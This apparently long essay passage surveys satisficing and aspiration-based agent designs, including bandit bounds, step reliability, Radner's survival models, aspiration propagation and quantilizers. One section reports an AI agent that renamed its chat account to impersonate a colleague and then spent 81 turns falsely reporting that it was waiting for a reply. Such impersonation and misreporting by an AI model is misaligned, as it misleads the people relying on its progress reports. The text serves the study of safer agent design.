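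The agent scores each option by adding up (result − current aspiration level) over all the times it has tried that option, then picks the option with the highest score. An untried option scores 0. The agent does not estimate probabilities or plan ahead. If an option does better than the aspiration level, its score grows and the agent sticks with it. If every option falls short, all the scores become negative, and the agent keeps switching to whichever is least negative.

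After each round, the aspiration level moves part of the way toward the best average result of any option so far. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this being realistic. The formula is the same as the salesperson's, except that it uses the best average instead of the latest result.

A realistic aspiration level can still keep an agent on the worse option. Suppose option A always gives 4, option B always gives 6, and the level starts at 3 and moves a fifth of the way toward the payoff after each choice. If the agent tries A first, it is satisfied. The level then rises toward 4 but never passes it, so the agent chooses A forever.

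The agent also has to be ambitious, and one of the paper's two ways to achieve this is to start with a high aspiration level. If the level starts at 10, the agent tries A, is badly disappointed, and switches to B, which also disappoints. It returns to A once, on the fifth round. As the level falls toward 6, B becomes less disappointing, and from the sixth round on the agent always chooses B. Gilboa and Schmeidler's first theorem covers options with random results. For any set of options and any probability below 100%, a high enough starting level ensures, with at least that probability, that the share of rounds in which the agent makes the best choice approaches 100%.

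But the agent can't know how high is high enough without knowing the options. The second way is to raise the level every so often to a fixed amount above the best average so far. If an agent is stuck on A with a level near 4, an eventual increase to 5 would make A unsatisfactory, and the agent would try B. Gilboa and Schmeidler's second theorem shows that if these increases never stop but become ever rarer, the share of best choices approaches 100% with probability 1, whatever the options and the starting level.

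Each condition has a job to do:

- The level must come down toward what the agent has actually achieved. If it stays very high, all the options seem almost equally bad and the agent chooses them about equally often.
- The increases must never stop, because the agent could still be stuck on an inferior option after the last one.
- They must also become rarer. Each one sends the agent back to inferior options for a while, and if that kept happening at a steady rate the share of bad choices would not fall to zero.
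- The agent must choose by total score and not by average. An agent that did everything by averages might never return to a good option that was unlucky the first few times.
- For the first theorem, the agent must judge old results by its current level. Otherwise, the best option could carry its early disappointments forever. The second theorem holds either way.

The number of options must also be finite, since a disappointed agent with an endless supply of untried options would keep trying new ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler expected a similar result for choices such as prices, where the options are infinite but a seller who has tried $20 has a good idea of what would happen at $20.01. *Case-based learning with different similarity functions* shows that the result generally fails in this setting. Under one broad class of assumptions about how much an agent learns about similar options from trying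 one, the agent ends up choosing only options at the extremes of the range. The agent ends up choosing optimally only under different assumptions and with a modified rule for the aspiration level.

Someone who wants a satisficer to stay one has some reason to worry, because the agent does come to choose as an expected-utility maximizer would, without setting out to. But following its own results would not have been enough. It also needed either very high initial standards or a recurring impulse to ask, in Gilboa and Schmeidler's words, "Why can't I do better than that?" The participants who left a stationary point in Selten's monopoly seem to have had such an impulse. Without it, an agent can remain satisfied with a mediocre option indefinitely. The theorems also assume that the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, and they describe behavior in the limit, which could take a very long time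 to approach. Few projects repeat a choice that often under the same conditions.

### Levels that stay fixed

An agent could also keep its aspiration level fixed. This works very well if some option meets the level. Researchers measure performance by adding up the agent's shortfalls across rounds. The shortfall in a round is the difference between the aspiration level and the chosen option's average reward, or zero if that average is at or above the level. A surplus in one round therefore does not make up for a shortfall in another. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) introduced this kind of measure, along with versions in which the agent also wants a certain degree of confidence that its choice is satisfactory.

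Standard methods for finding the best option never entirely stop trying the others. The number of times they try an inferior option grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so their total shortfall keeps growing, though slowly. *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) shows that a satisficer can do better. Its method, Sat-UCB, starts by trying every option once. After that, if any option's average so far meets the aspiration level, it chooses one that does. If none does, it calculates an optimistic estimate for each option by adding a margin for uncertainty to the average, and picks at random among the options whose estimates meet the level. If no estimate meets the level, it picks the option with the highest estimate, as a standard maximizing method would.

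Michel and colleagues prove that if the best option is strictly above the level, the expected total shortfall stays below a fixed limit however long the run. Each unsatisfactory option contributes at most

d + 2/d + 7d/e^2,

where d is how far that option's average falls below the level and e is how far the best option's average exceeds it. Suppose the best option averages 0.9 and two others average 0.5. With a level of 0.7, the total shortfall is at most about 90, whether the agent plays a thousand rounds or a billion. With a level of 0.8, the limit is about 434. The guarantee weakens quickly as the level approaches the best option, although Michel and colleagues do not know whether the last term, which causes this, is really necessary.

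The result contradicts an earlier claim by Reverdy and colleagues that the shortfall must grow logarithmically for satisficers too. Michel and colleagues traced the mistake to the use of a theorem about agents that must find every option above the level, whereas a satisficer needs only one. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) gives a fixed limit on the shortfall for a wider set of problems, including some with a continuous range of options, where an agent cannot test the options one by one.

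If no option meets the aspiration level, every round falls short, so the total shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the run. Michel and colleagues prove that in this case Sat-UCB finds the best option about as well as standard methods do. Once the agent has enough evidence that no option is good enough, it applies the third rule most of the time. A satisficer of this design therefore acts as a maximizer when its aspiration level is impossible to meet, even though the level has not changed.

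Other satisficers do worse. Shinriki and colleagues studied one that multiplies each option's share of past rounds by the amount its average is above or below the level, which ranks the options the same way as Gilboa and Schmeidler's scores. With a fixed, unattainable level, the agent is therefore ambitious but never realistic, and it keeps switching among the options forever. If two options average 0.9 and 0.5 and the level is 1, the agent chooses them in inverse proportion to their shortfalls of 0.1 and 0.5, so it keeps choosing the worse one about a sixth of the time. In 1,000 simulated runs with eight options and a level of 1, the loss compared with always choosing the best option grew linearly.

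Shinriki and colleagues then used a rule that lowers the level as evidence accumulates. It sets the level a little above the best average so far, with a margin that shrinks as the agent becomes surer that the other options are worse. In the two-option example, if the averages hold steady, the level is still 1 after two tries of the worse option, 0.96 after four and 0.90 after ten. The rule greatly reduced the loss in the simulations, to less than that of a variant of Sat-UCB, but there is no proof that it always will. An earlier theorem guarantees that the original method has a finite total loss if the level is fixed between the averages of the best and second-best options, but the theorem does not apply to a level that moves.

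Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent adjusts its level in both directions, whereas this rule never raises the level above where it started. The rule also recalculates the level from the original target each time, so a run of bad luck does not lower it permanently. An agent that starts with an impossible target ends up with a level close to the best it can do, and then has the same target as a maximizer. An agent that starts with an attainable target can keep it, and has no reason to keep searching once it finds an option that reliably meets it.

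## Do good-enough steps add up to a good-enough project?

Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and failures are independent and can't be repaired, the project succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Raising that to 90% requires each step to be about 99.9% reliable. A fairly relaxed target for the whole project can therefore require near-perfect steps.

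Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a general formula. If each step works with probability p, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s is about

ln(s) / ln(p).

If each step has a 99% chance of success, the chance of finishing is 90% for a project of ten steps and 50% for one of 69. At 99.9% per step, projects can be about ten times longer with the same chances of finishing.

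The formula also implies that raising the success rate from 50% to 80% requires a chain about a third as long. Ord (2025) derived the same ratio for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measuring a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The tasks that agents completed 80% of the time were only a sixth to a quarter as long as those they completed half the time.

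One possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such differences can hide whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant during a task. Zhao also asked two language models for twice as many steps and scored only the first steps, which the shorter and longer tasks shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer task. A step that is 99% reliable when tested alone may therefore be less reliable in a long project.

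Failures can also cause further failures. Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running total over many turns and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

### Failures that can be repaired

If the agent notices each failure and can retry the step once, a step fails for good only when both attempts fail. That happens once in 10,000 times, so the 100-step project succeeds about 99% of the time. Allowing one retry per step raises the project's chance of success more than cutting the error rate tenfold would.

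Most of this gain depends on the agent noticing its failures. If it notices only half of them, the project succeeds about 60% of the time. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten AI agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents checked their finished work almost every time. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time, but when it reported no error, the work was correct only about 52% of the time. The 52% figure depends on how hard the tasks were, since an agent that rarely makes mistakes will rarely approve one, but on these tasks, passing the agent's own check was weak evidence of success.

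An agent that cannot recognize its errors can still filter them out by voting among several answers, provided the right answer is the most common one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves. For even a 90% chance of a perfect solution, the system needed an error rate of about one in ten million per move, so it sampled at least three answers for every move and chose between them by vote. Few projects can be divided into steps this small and uniform.

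A step can also pass its check without doing what the project needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The step was good enough by the standard "a message to Alex has gone out", but the next step needed an answer from someone who knew where the code was.

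### Hora and Tempus

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) tells a parable about two watchmakers who build watches of about 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

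Suppose each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Tempus finishes only about 44 of every million watches he starts, and he loses about 100 parts' worth of work on average when he is interrupted. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he finishes nine out of ten assemblies without interruption and loses only about five parts' worth of work when he is interrupted. Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

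A question sheet for a course at MIT credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out that the calculation is wrong, though only by a factor of two. To add n parts in a row without interruption, when the chance of one is p each time, takes on average

((1 − p)^−n − 1) / p

additions. This comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus's 1,000 parts and about 1,170 for Hora's 111 assemblies, so the ratio is nearer 2,000.

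Hora and Tempus are equally good at adding parts, and the phone interrupts them equally often. Hora's advantage is that his intermediate results are stable, so he can finish long work without near-perfect steps. Stable intermediate results also make satisficing easier. As noted earlier, the weak point in judging a step is estimating the value of the position it leaves the agent in. If that position is a stable subassembly, the agent can judge it without planning the rest of the watch.

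Hora's stable subassemblies take extra work to join, so without interruptions he would need 1,110 additions to Tempus's 1,000. His method is faster only if interruptions come more often than about once in 5,000 additions.

The same trade-off determines how often an agent should stop to check its work. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, analyze an agent that checks after every k steps and returns to its last approved result if it finds an error. When errors are rare, the best k is roughly

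√(cost of a check / error rate per step),

with the cost measured in steps. They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations, each of which used the previous result. The model made an error in about 4.9% of steps, and a check cost about 0.87 of a step, so the formula gives a check about every four steps. Without checks, the model got 51 of 100 chains right. With a check every four steps it got 99 right, for about 25 steps' worth of computation per chain instead of 16. A program had worked out in advance what each group of steps should do to a number, which made checking easier than it would be in most real work.

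A step can seem finished and still rest on a mistaken assumption. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the typical run, the first fatal error came less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have repeated it. Since all the runs had failed, we can't tell from them how often agents catch such errors in time. The findings do suggest that a saved result helps most when the agent has checked both the result and the assumptions behind it.

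### Several parts that all need attention

In a chain, the agent can forget each step once it is finished, but many projects have parts that get worse when neglected, such as the crews on a building site or the products of a company. *Satisficing* (Radner, 1975) models a manager who can work on only one activity in each period. That activity's performance improves on average, while every neglected activity declines on average, and both changes are partly random. The manager survives as long as no activity's performance falls to zero.

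Managers often "put out fires", dealing with whatever is giving the most trouble. In Radner's version, the manager always works on the activity with the lowest performance, and stays with the current activity if it is tied for lowest. This is a form of satisficing in which the aspiration level for every activity is just above the current lowest performance.

To hold an activity steady, the manager must give it a share of time equal to

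loss when neglected / (gain when attended + loss when neglected).

If an activity gains 5 points in a week of attention and loses 1 in a week of neglect, it needs a sixth of the manager's time to hold steady. Radner showed that survival is possible if these shares add up to less than 1, and impossible under any rule if they don't. When it is possible, always working on the activity that is doing worst gives the manager some chance of surviving, and all the activities grow at the same average rate in the long run. With three activities like the one above, each gains 1 point a week on average. With six, the shares add up to 1, so eventual failure is certain.

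*On the allocation of effort* (Radner and Rothschild, 1975) also considers a manager who divides the time in constant shares and one who stays with a winner, always working on the activity that is doing best. Constant shares can work too, but only if every activity gets more time than it needs to hold steady. Suppose one of the three activities is harder, gaining only 3 points a week when the manager works on it and losing 3 when it is neglected. It needs half the manager's time to hold steady, so with equal shares it would lose a point a week. A manager who puts out fires ends up giving it about 56% of the time and the other two 22% each, without knowing any of the rates.

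Staying with a winner makes the project fail if every activity must survive, because the leader pulls further ahead and the neglected activities eventually fall to zero. The rule makes more sense when the activities are alternatives and the project needs only one of them, as with Weitzman's two technologies.

Putting out fires needs very little information, which makes it attractive to a satisficer. But Radner's theorem guarantees only that survival is possible, and a manager who starts with little in reserve may still be likely to fail. The theorem also does not show that putting out fires gives the best chance of survival.

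Radner's model of a single activity shows why a reserve matters. The manager rests until performance has dropped a set distance below its last satisfactory level, then works until it recovers. A good final week can carry performance past the old level, and the higher level then becomes the new standard, so the standard never falls and tends to rise. If performance grows on average, the risk of ruin shrinks exponentially as the starting level rises. If the manager's work only restored the old level, there would be no growth, and Radner proves that bad luck would eventually ruin the activity. So an agent that has to last indefinitely in this model needs rising performance to stay safe, even if it doesn't want more. A project with an end date needs only enough reserve to reach that date.

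### Falling behind

An agent that has fallen behind may no longer be able to reach its target by ordinary work. The standard model is a gambler who wants to turn 10 units into 20 by betting on red in American roulette, where red wins 18 times out of 38. The gambler cares only about reaching 20, and so is a target-probability maximizer. A single bet of all 10 units succeeds 47% of the time. LibreTexts' *Timid Play* describes betting one unit at a time until the total reaches 0 or 20, which succeeds only 26% of the time.

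Small bets expose more money to the bad odds than large ones do, even though they seem more prudent. The gambler who bets one unit at a time makes about 92 bets on average and loses an average of about a nineteenth of a unit on each. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that the optimal strategy at unfavourable odds is bold play, which means always betting everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

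*Red and Black* (1997) explains that the advice reverses at favourable odds, where small bets are best. If red won 20 times out of 38, unit bets would succeed 74% of the time and a single large bet 53%. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* finds that when two players bet against each other, in equilibrium the player with unfavourable odds plays boldly and the one with favourable odds plays timidly. The same goal can therefore make an agent cautious while ordinary work is likely to succeed and reckless once it isn't. An agent that recomputes the remaining target after each step will at least discover a shortfall early, when ordinary work may still close it.

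A goal of mere survival can have the same effect. Radner, in *Linear Models Of Economic Survival Under Production Uncertainty*, considers an investor who wants only to maximize the chance of staying solvent. In some cases, the investor's best policy is to seek risk whenever their fortune is below a critical level.

People do not always respond this way. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, concluded that managers take risks, but through processes that differ somewhat from those in theories of choice. They later developed an account in which managers compare their resources with both an aspiration level and a survival point, and act according to which one they are focused on. Managers focused on a missed target tend to take more risk, while those focused on the threat of bankruptcy may become more cautious. *Aspirations or survival* tested this account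 in four randomized studies. In the first, people focused on the aspiration level were more likely to choose a risky option when they were below it than when they were above it.

### Modest targets and extreme conduct

The size of the target has little effect on how extreme the behavior becomes. If the roulette player has 10 units and wants only 11, bold play starts with a bet of 1 unit, followed after successive losses by bets of 2, 4, and the remaining 3. The player reaches 11 about 89% of the time and otherwise loses all 10 units.

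A capped maximizer with the same target would not bet at all, because every bet lowers its expected total. This is true only if near misses have some value. If the project is a bridge, and nine tenths of a bridge is worth nothing, the capped maximizer has the same preferences as the target-probability maximizer and will make the same bets.

Both kinds of agent can also go to extremes when things are going well, like the system that kept working after it had painted a car pink. In the 100-step project, one retry per step raises the chance of success to about 99%, and two raise it to 99.99%. Both agents would still keep adding retries, as long as retries use up nothing they value. Someone satisfied with a 90% chance can stop once 91 of the 100 steps have a retry.

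That agent satisfices on the probability of success, which seems the safest of these designs for a long task while 90% remains achievable. If it falls so far behind that no plan offers 90%, its rule rejects every plan. It could then accept a lower chance of success, settle for a smaller project or ask for help. If it instead looks for the plan that comes closest to 90%, it becomes a target-probability maximizer when the odds are worst, and bold play is then its best strategy.

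## Can a target for the whole task be passed down from step to step?

An agent that wants a 90% chance of finishing a project still has to decide what to aim for in today's step. An obvious method is to subtract what it has achieved so far from the target and aim for the rest. A walker who wants to cover 100 miles in five days, and covers 30 on the first, has 70 left for the other four. This works well when the agent controls its results, but when chance plays a part, the remainder can fall outside the range the agent can still achieve, and it may then miss its target on average.

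*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) describes a way to pass a target from step to step, called aspiration propagation. After each step, the agent works out what the rest of the task must deliver to meet the original target. The method comes from SatisfIA, a research project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research whose aim is for people to give AI systems goals without a quantity to maximize. One of the project's examples is to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. A two-sided target like the one for temperature affects whether an agent has a reason to turn itself into a maximizer.

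### A shopping trip

The agent needs to model its task as a Markov decision process, which lists the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Usually each move also earns a reward, which the agent tries to accumulate. Here each move instead changes some measured quantity, such as a stock of apples, and nobody assumes that more is better. In the simplest version, the agent tries to make the expected total equal a given number.

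The project's example is a household robot that fetches apples from a market. It can walk, which always gets it there, or take public transport, which gets it there before closing time two times in three. It can also stay at home. At the market it buys either one or two packs of three apples. Its target is an average of 2.5 apples.

Subtraction fails here if the robot goes by public transport. When it reaches the market it has no apples yet, so 2.5 remain. The market sells at least three, so the robot buys three, and because it arrives only two times in three, it averages 2. Aspiration propagation works as follows:

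1. Before starting, the agent works backward from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach from each state and after each action. From the market, the robot can get between 3 and 6 apples. The range is also 3 to 6 for walking, 2 to 4 for public transport, and just 0 for staying at home.
2. The agent gives each action a target of its own. This is the current target if it lies in the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range. With a current target of 2.5, walking gets 3, public transport 2.5 and staying at home 0.
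3. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one, and another whose target is at or above it.
4. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current target.
5. It acts, sees which state it has reached, and sets a new target. If the action's target was a quarter of the way up the action's range, the new target is a quarter of the way up the new state's range. The agent then returns to the second step.

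Suppose the robot randomizes between staying at home, with a target of 0, and walking, with a target of 3. These targets average 2.5 if it walks with probability 5/6. When it walks, its target is at the bottom of the range, so it arrives at the market with a target at the bottom of the market's range and buys one pack.

If it picks staying at home and public transport instead, it takes public transport for certain, because that action's target is 2.5. This is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It meets this target by buying two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. If it arrives too late, its target becomes 0. Two thirds of 3.75 is 2.5, so the higher target at the market makes up for the times the robot arrives too late, and the average stays at 2.5.

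The proof that this always works runs backward from the end of the task, where there is nothing left to gain and the target is 0. Suppose the agent meets its targets on average from every later state. The fourth step preserves the average by construction. The fifth preserves it because an action's lowest expected total is the average, over the states the action may lead to, of what the agent gains on the way plus the lowest total it can expect from there. The same is true of the highest total. A point a quarter of the way between the two is therefore the average of the gain plus the point a quarter of the way up each next state's range. So the agent also meets its target on average one step earlier, and the argument repeats back to the start. The original target only has to lie in the first state's range.

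### The same average by different routes

A much cruder method also meets the target. The agent tosses a weighted coin at the start and then either maximizes or minimizes for the whole task. The robot would get six apples with probability 5/12 and otherwise stay at home.

| Method | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Average | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk or stay at home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
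| Take public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| Maximize or minimize | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

For apples the crude method is only a nuisance, but the project's researchers point out that an AI system told to restore the pre-industrial climate could use it to choose between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, and the average temperature would be exactly right. Meeting the target on average is therefore no evidence that an agent is behaving acceptably.

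Much depends on how the agent uses the freedom in the third step. A maximizer usually has only one best policy (a rule for what to do in every state), or a few equivalent ones, but many policies meet a typical target. The hope is that the agent can pick a safe one.

Preferring actions whose own targets are close to the current one does not reliably reduce the variance. In the example, this rule favors public transport, whose target matches exactly, although walking or staying at home gives a smaller variance.

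Rules for avoiding extreme actions can also backfire. In one example, an agent had to end a week with fourteen apples and could harvest or eat up to six a day. Under a rule that kept its target near the middle of the range still possible, it harvested six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and none after that. Under a rule that kept each day's harvest small, it did nothing for four days, harvested two apples on the fifth, and then had to harvest six on each of the last two. Adding the two rules together still led it to harvest six on the first day. All these rules consider only one step ahead, so they don't account for the extreme actions that a moderate choice today may require later.

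Dima and colleagues therefore propose criteria that cover the rest of the task. One measures how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings from the next state on, so that the agent can avoid positions where a malfunction would do great damage. Since any such criterion may be flawed, they recommend that the agent choose actions at random, favoring those with better scores, rather than always take the one with the best score. They also regard randomness as a safeguard in itself, because a randomly drawn action is unlikely to be unusually harmful.

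Choosing at random among adequate actions gives less protection over a long task. If one in a thousand of those actions is disastrous and the agent chooses again at random at each step, it has about a 10% chance of taking a disastrous action within 100 steps. Randomness helps most when harmful actions are extremely rare or the safety criteria have already removed most of them.

### Luck stays in the total

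The fifth step does not correct for luck. Suppose an action brings either 0 or 2 units, with equal probability, and the agent can then get anything from 0 to 10 in the rest of the task. The expected total ranges from 1 to 11, so a target of 6 is halfway up. After the action, the new target is halfway from 0 to 10, which is 5 either way, so the agent ends up with a total of 5 or 7. If the agent instead subtracted what it had received from its original target, it would aim for 6 more units after bad luck and 4 after good luck, and its total would be exactly 6 in both cases.

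If there are 100 such steps, an agent that rescales typically ends up about 10 units from its target. An agent that subtracts can keep correcting as long as it has room. Dima and colleagues' general scheme allows either method if the new targets are all within reach and give the right average. An agent could therefore subtract where every possible remainder is feasible and rescale otherwise.

Letting luck affect the total also has an advantage. An agent that rescales its target has no reason to try to win back its losses, unlike the gambler at the roulette table. It accepts that its total will be low on this attempt and high on others.

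Whether this is acceptable depends on the task. A household that eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve can set each week's target at 26 minus the apples it has. If the robot brings home too few one week, the next target is higher, and the stock stays about right. A bridge gets built only once, so meeting the target on average over many bridges does little to make up for missing it on that one.

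For such a task, the agent can count an acceptable ending as 1 and any other as 0. The expected total is then the probability of success, and the method applies as before. But a target of exactly 90% would force an agent that could succeed 99% of the time to sometimes fail on purpose. A target of at least 90% avoids this but removes the upper limit.

### When "at least" becomes "about"

The method also works with a range of acceptable averages. The agent shifts the range until it fits inside what an action can deliver, narrowing it if necessary. The agent never widens the range, which ensures that a mixture of two actions stays within the original range.

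With range targets, an agent can drift away from maximizing. Suppose the market is too far to walk to, so the robot can average at most 4 apples, and the household wants an average of at least 2.5. The target range is then 2.5 to 4, which is ordinary satisficing because it extends to the highest average possible. The robot takes public transport and arrives. Dima and colleagues rescale the middle of the range and keep its width if it fits, so the new target runs from about 4.1 to 5.6. Buying two packs would bring 6 apples, so the robot can no longer do so every time, but only at most seven times in eight.

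Dima and colleagues note that a satisficer can become an agent with a two-sided target in this way. If the robot rescaled both ends of the range instead, its target at the market would run from 3.75 to 6, and it would still be a satisficer. Whether the robot remains a satisficer in this example depends on a detail of how it updates its target.

### Several measures at once

Most tasks involve more than one quantity. A shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than a euro each. Dima and colleagues represent this goal as a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and money spent. Like Simon's job seeker, the agent never combines these quantities into a single score.

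The set must be convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. If an agent randomizes between two acceptable policies, its average result lies on that line, so convexity ensures that the mixture is acceptable too.

With one measure, the expected totals the agent can achieve form a range with two ends. With two measures, they form a polygon, which may have many corners, and the agent would have to keep track of one for every state and action. Dima and colleagues replace each polygon with a triangle inside it, whose corners are the expected totals of three reference policies. The agent can reach any point in the triangle by mixing the three policies, so a target inside it is feasible. With three measures, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron with four reference policies, and so on. These shapes are called simplices. They leave out some of what the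 agent could achieve, but for any feasible target there are reference policies whose simplex includes at least part of it.

To choose an action, the agent slides a copy of its target set toward the action's simplex and shrinks the copy if it does not fit. A single pair of actions may not balance several measures at once, so the agent picks one action freely and one counterweight action for each corner of the current state's simplex. For example, if the free choice tends to cost too much, one or more of the counterweights will bring the average cost back to an acceptable level. The agent then gives the free choice the highest probability that keeps the average acceptable. The safety criteria have the most influence here.

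If the agent narrows its target set for each action, it can give the action it chose freely a higher probability now, but it has less room later. Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that uses up the room evenly and ends with a single point. In their ten-step run on a small grid with two measures, the final point was still inside the original target set. Instead of shrinking the set, the agent can cut off the parts that don't fit. This keeps the set larger, but each cut can add sides, and the number of corners may grow very large over a long task.

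### What the agent has to know

The guarantee depends on a correct model. If public transport gets the robot to the market half the time instead of the two thirds its model assumes, the robot still sets a target of 3.75 on arrival and averages 1.875 apples, a quarter less than it should. The five steps would not reveal the error, so the agent needs a separate way to learn from its results.

The proof also assumes that the number of states is finite and that the agent can never return to an earlier one. The second condition is easy to meet in a task with a deadline, because the agent can include the time in its description of the state. Being at the market at noon is then a different state from being there at one o'clock.

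The number of states is a greater obstacle. The preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions from a state, through an action, to a next state. After the preparation, the work at each step is proportional to the number of actions and does not depend on the number of states. With several measures and a simplex as the target set, the theoretical limit on the work of choosing an action rises with the fourth power of the number of measures, so doubling the number of measures multiplies the limit by 16.

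Dima and colleagues have not proved how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but they tested their search on random tasks with ten steps, two actions at each step and two possible results of each action. With eight measures, they needed fewer than 17 attempts on average. A ten-step task of this kind has about a million possible endings, and a twenty-step one would have about a trillion, unless many routes led to the same state.

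Unlike Simon's agent, which satisficed because it could not plan a whole sequence, the SatisfIA agent works out the best and worst possible plans for the entire task so that it can aim between them. Its goal is more modest than a maximizer's, but it needs as much knowledge and somewhat more computation.

As a remedy, *Aspiration-based designs: Outlook* suggests splitting a complex task into a hierarchy of subtasks. For example, the upper level might decide to buy six apples from a certain merchant. The lower level would then take six apples as its target and need a model only of the merchant's stall. To set sensible targets, though, the upper level needs a fairly good estimate of what each subtask can achieve.

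Using extreme policies as reference points also carries a risk. When the current target is outside an action's range, the action gets a target at one end of the range, and an agent that takes it must then maximize or minimize for the rest of the task. The robot that walked to the market was a minimizer from then on. That was harmless, but an agent with an average target could become a maximizer by choosing an action whose highest possible total was below its target. One remedy is to use more moderate policies as the ends of the range, though this rules out some targets that the agent could have met.

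### Learning the ranges

If nobody can write down a model, the agent has to learn what is possible by trial and error. In 2023, before the project turned to planning, an intern working with Heitzig adapted Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent gradually improves its estimates of the total reward each action leads to.

The first version set the target at each step a fixed fraction of the way from the worst action to the best. The overall result was hard to predict. In one example with a maximum reward of 20, an agent that aimed halfway at each step averaged 5, because it had to do well twice in a row to get the full reward. Later versions also estimated the lowest and highest possible totals and rescaled the target after each step. They showed promise on bandit problems but fell short in more complex settings.

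The main difficulty was that an agent that rescales its target at each step needs accurate estimates of the reward each action leads to, whereas a maximizer only needs to rank its actions correctly. Early in training the estimates were too low, so even a modest target seemed to require the most rewarding actions. An agent that underestimates what it can achieve may therefore act like a maximizer, even though its target for the whole task has not changed.

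Subtraction gave more stable results, because an agent that had collected too much could often stop. In another version, which trained the lower and upper estimates separately, rescaling matched subtraction on a bandit problem and a boat-racing game after a million training steps. The agent still did poorly on an empty grid where it only had to find the exit. Dima and colleagues later reported more encouraging preliminary experiments with a single measure.

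Other researchers have trained systems to accept a target total as an input. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) defines a good action as one whose expected total is close to the requested one. It uses the expected total because a single run may miss through bad luck, and it allows for targets that no available action can match. But it calculates each action's expected total by assuming the best reliable continuation. With no limit on which continuations count as reliable, the robot's three actions are worth 6, 4 and 0, and none of them matches a target of 2.5. A robot with a target of 4 would take public transport, and would then have to buy as many apples as possible to achieve an expected total of 4.

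*R2L* (2025) also carries a target from step to step by including the remaining total in the state description. The agent then maximizes the probability of reaching or exceeding that total, so keeping track of what remains does not make an agent moderate.

### Drawing from a trusted distribution

Quantilizers limit an agent's behavior differently, by keeping it close to what a trusted person would do. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes Jessica Taylor's proposal. A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the best tenth. If q is 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions the person might take.

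*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof that quantilization makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution. Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If a person would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most one time in 100,000.

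That bound applies to one choice. If the agent makes a separate draw at each of n steps, a whole sequence of actions can become up to 1/q^n times as likely. Suppose a human trader doubles a losing position one day in ten, independently of other days, and that doubling six days in a row bankrupts the firm. The trader would do this in about one in a million six-day periods. If doubling has the highest expected utility each day, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 doubles every day and is certain to bankrupt the firm, even though the trader might well have doubled on any one of those days.

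To limit the overall factor to 10 over 100 steps, the agent would have to draw from the top 97.7% of actions at each step, which is almost the same as imitation. The 100-step project needed near-perfect steps for the same reason.

The problem disappears if the steps do not affect one another and their harms add up. Total expected harm rises by a factor of at most 1/q, however many steps there are. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends this idea to Markov decision processes. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty within the reward and shows that a suitable policy can depend only on the current state. An agent can compute this policy in polynomial time, so this kind of quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary maximizing.

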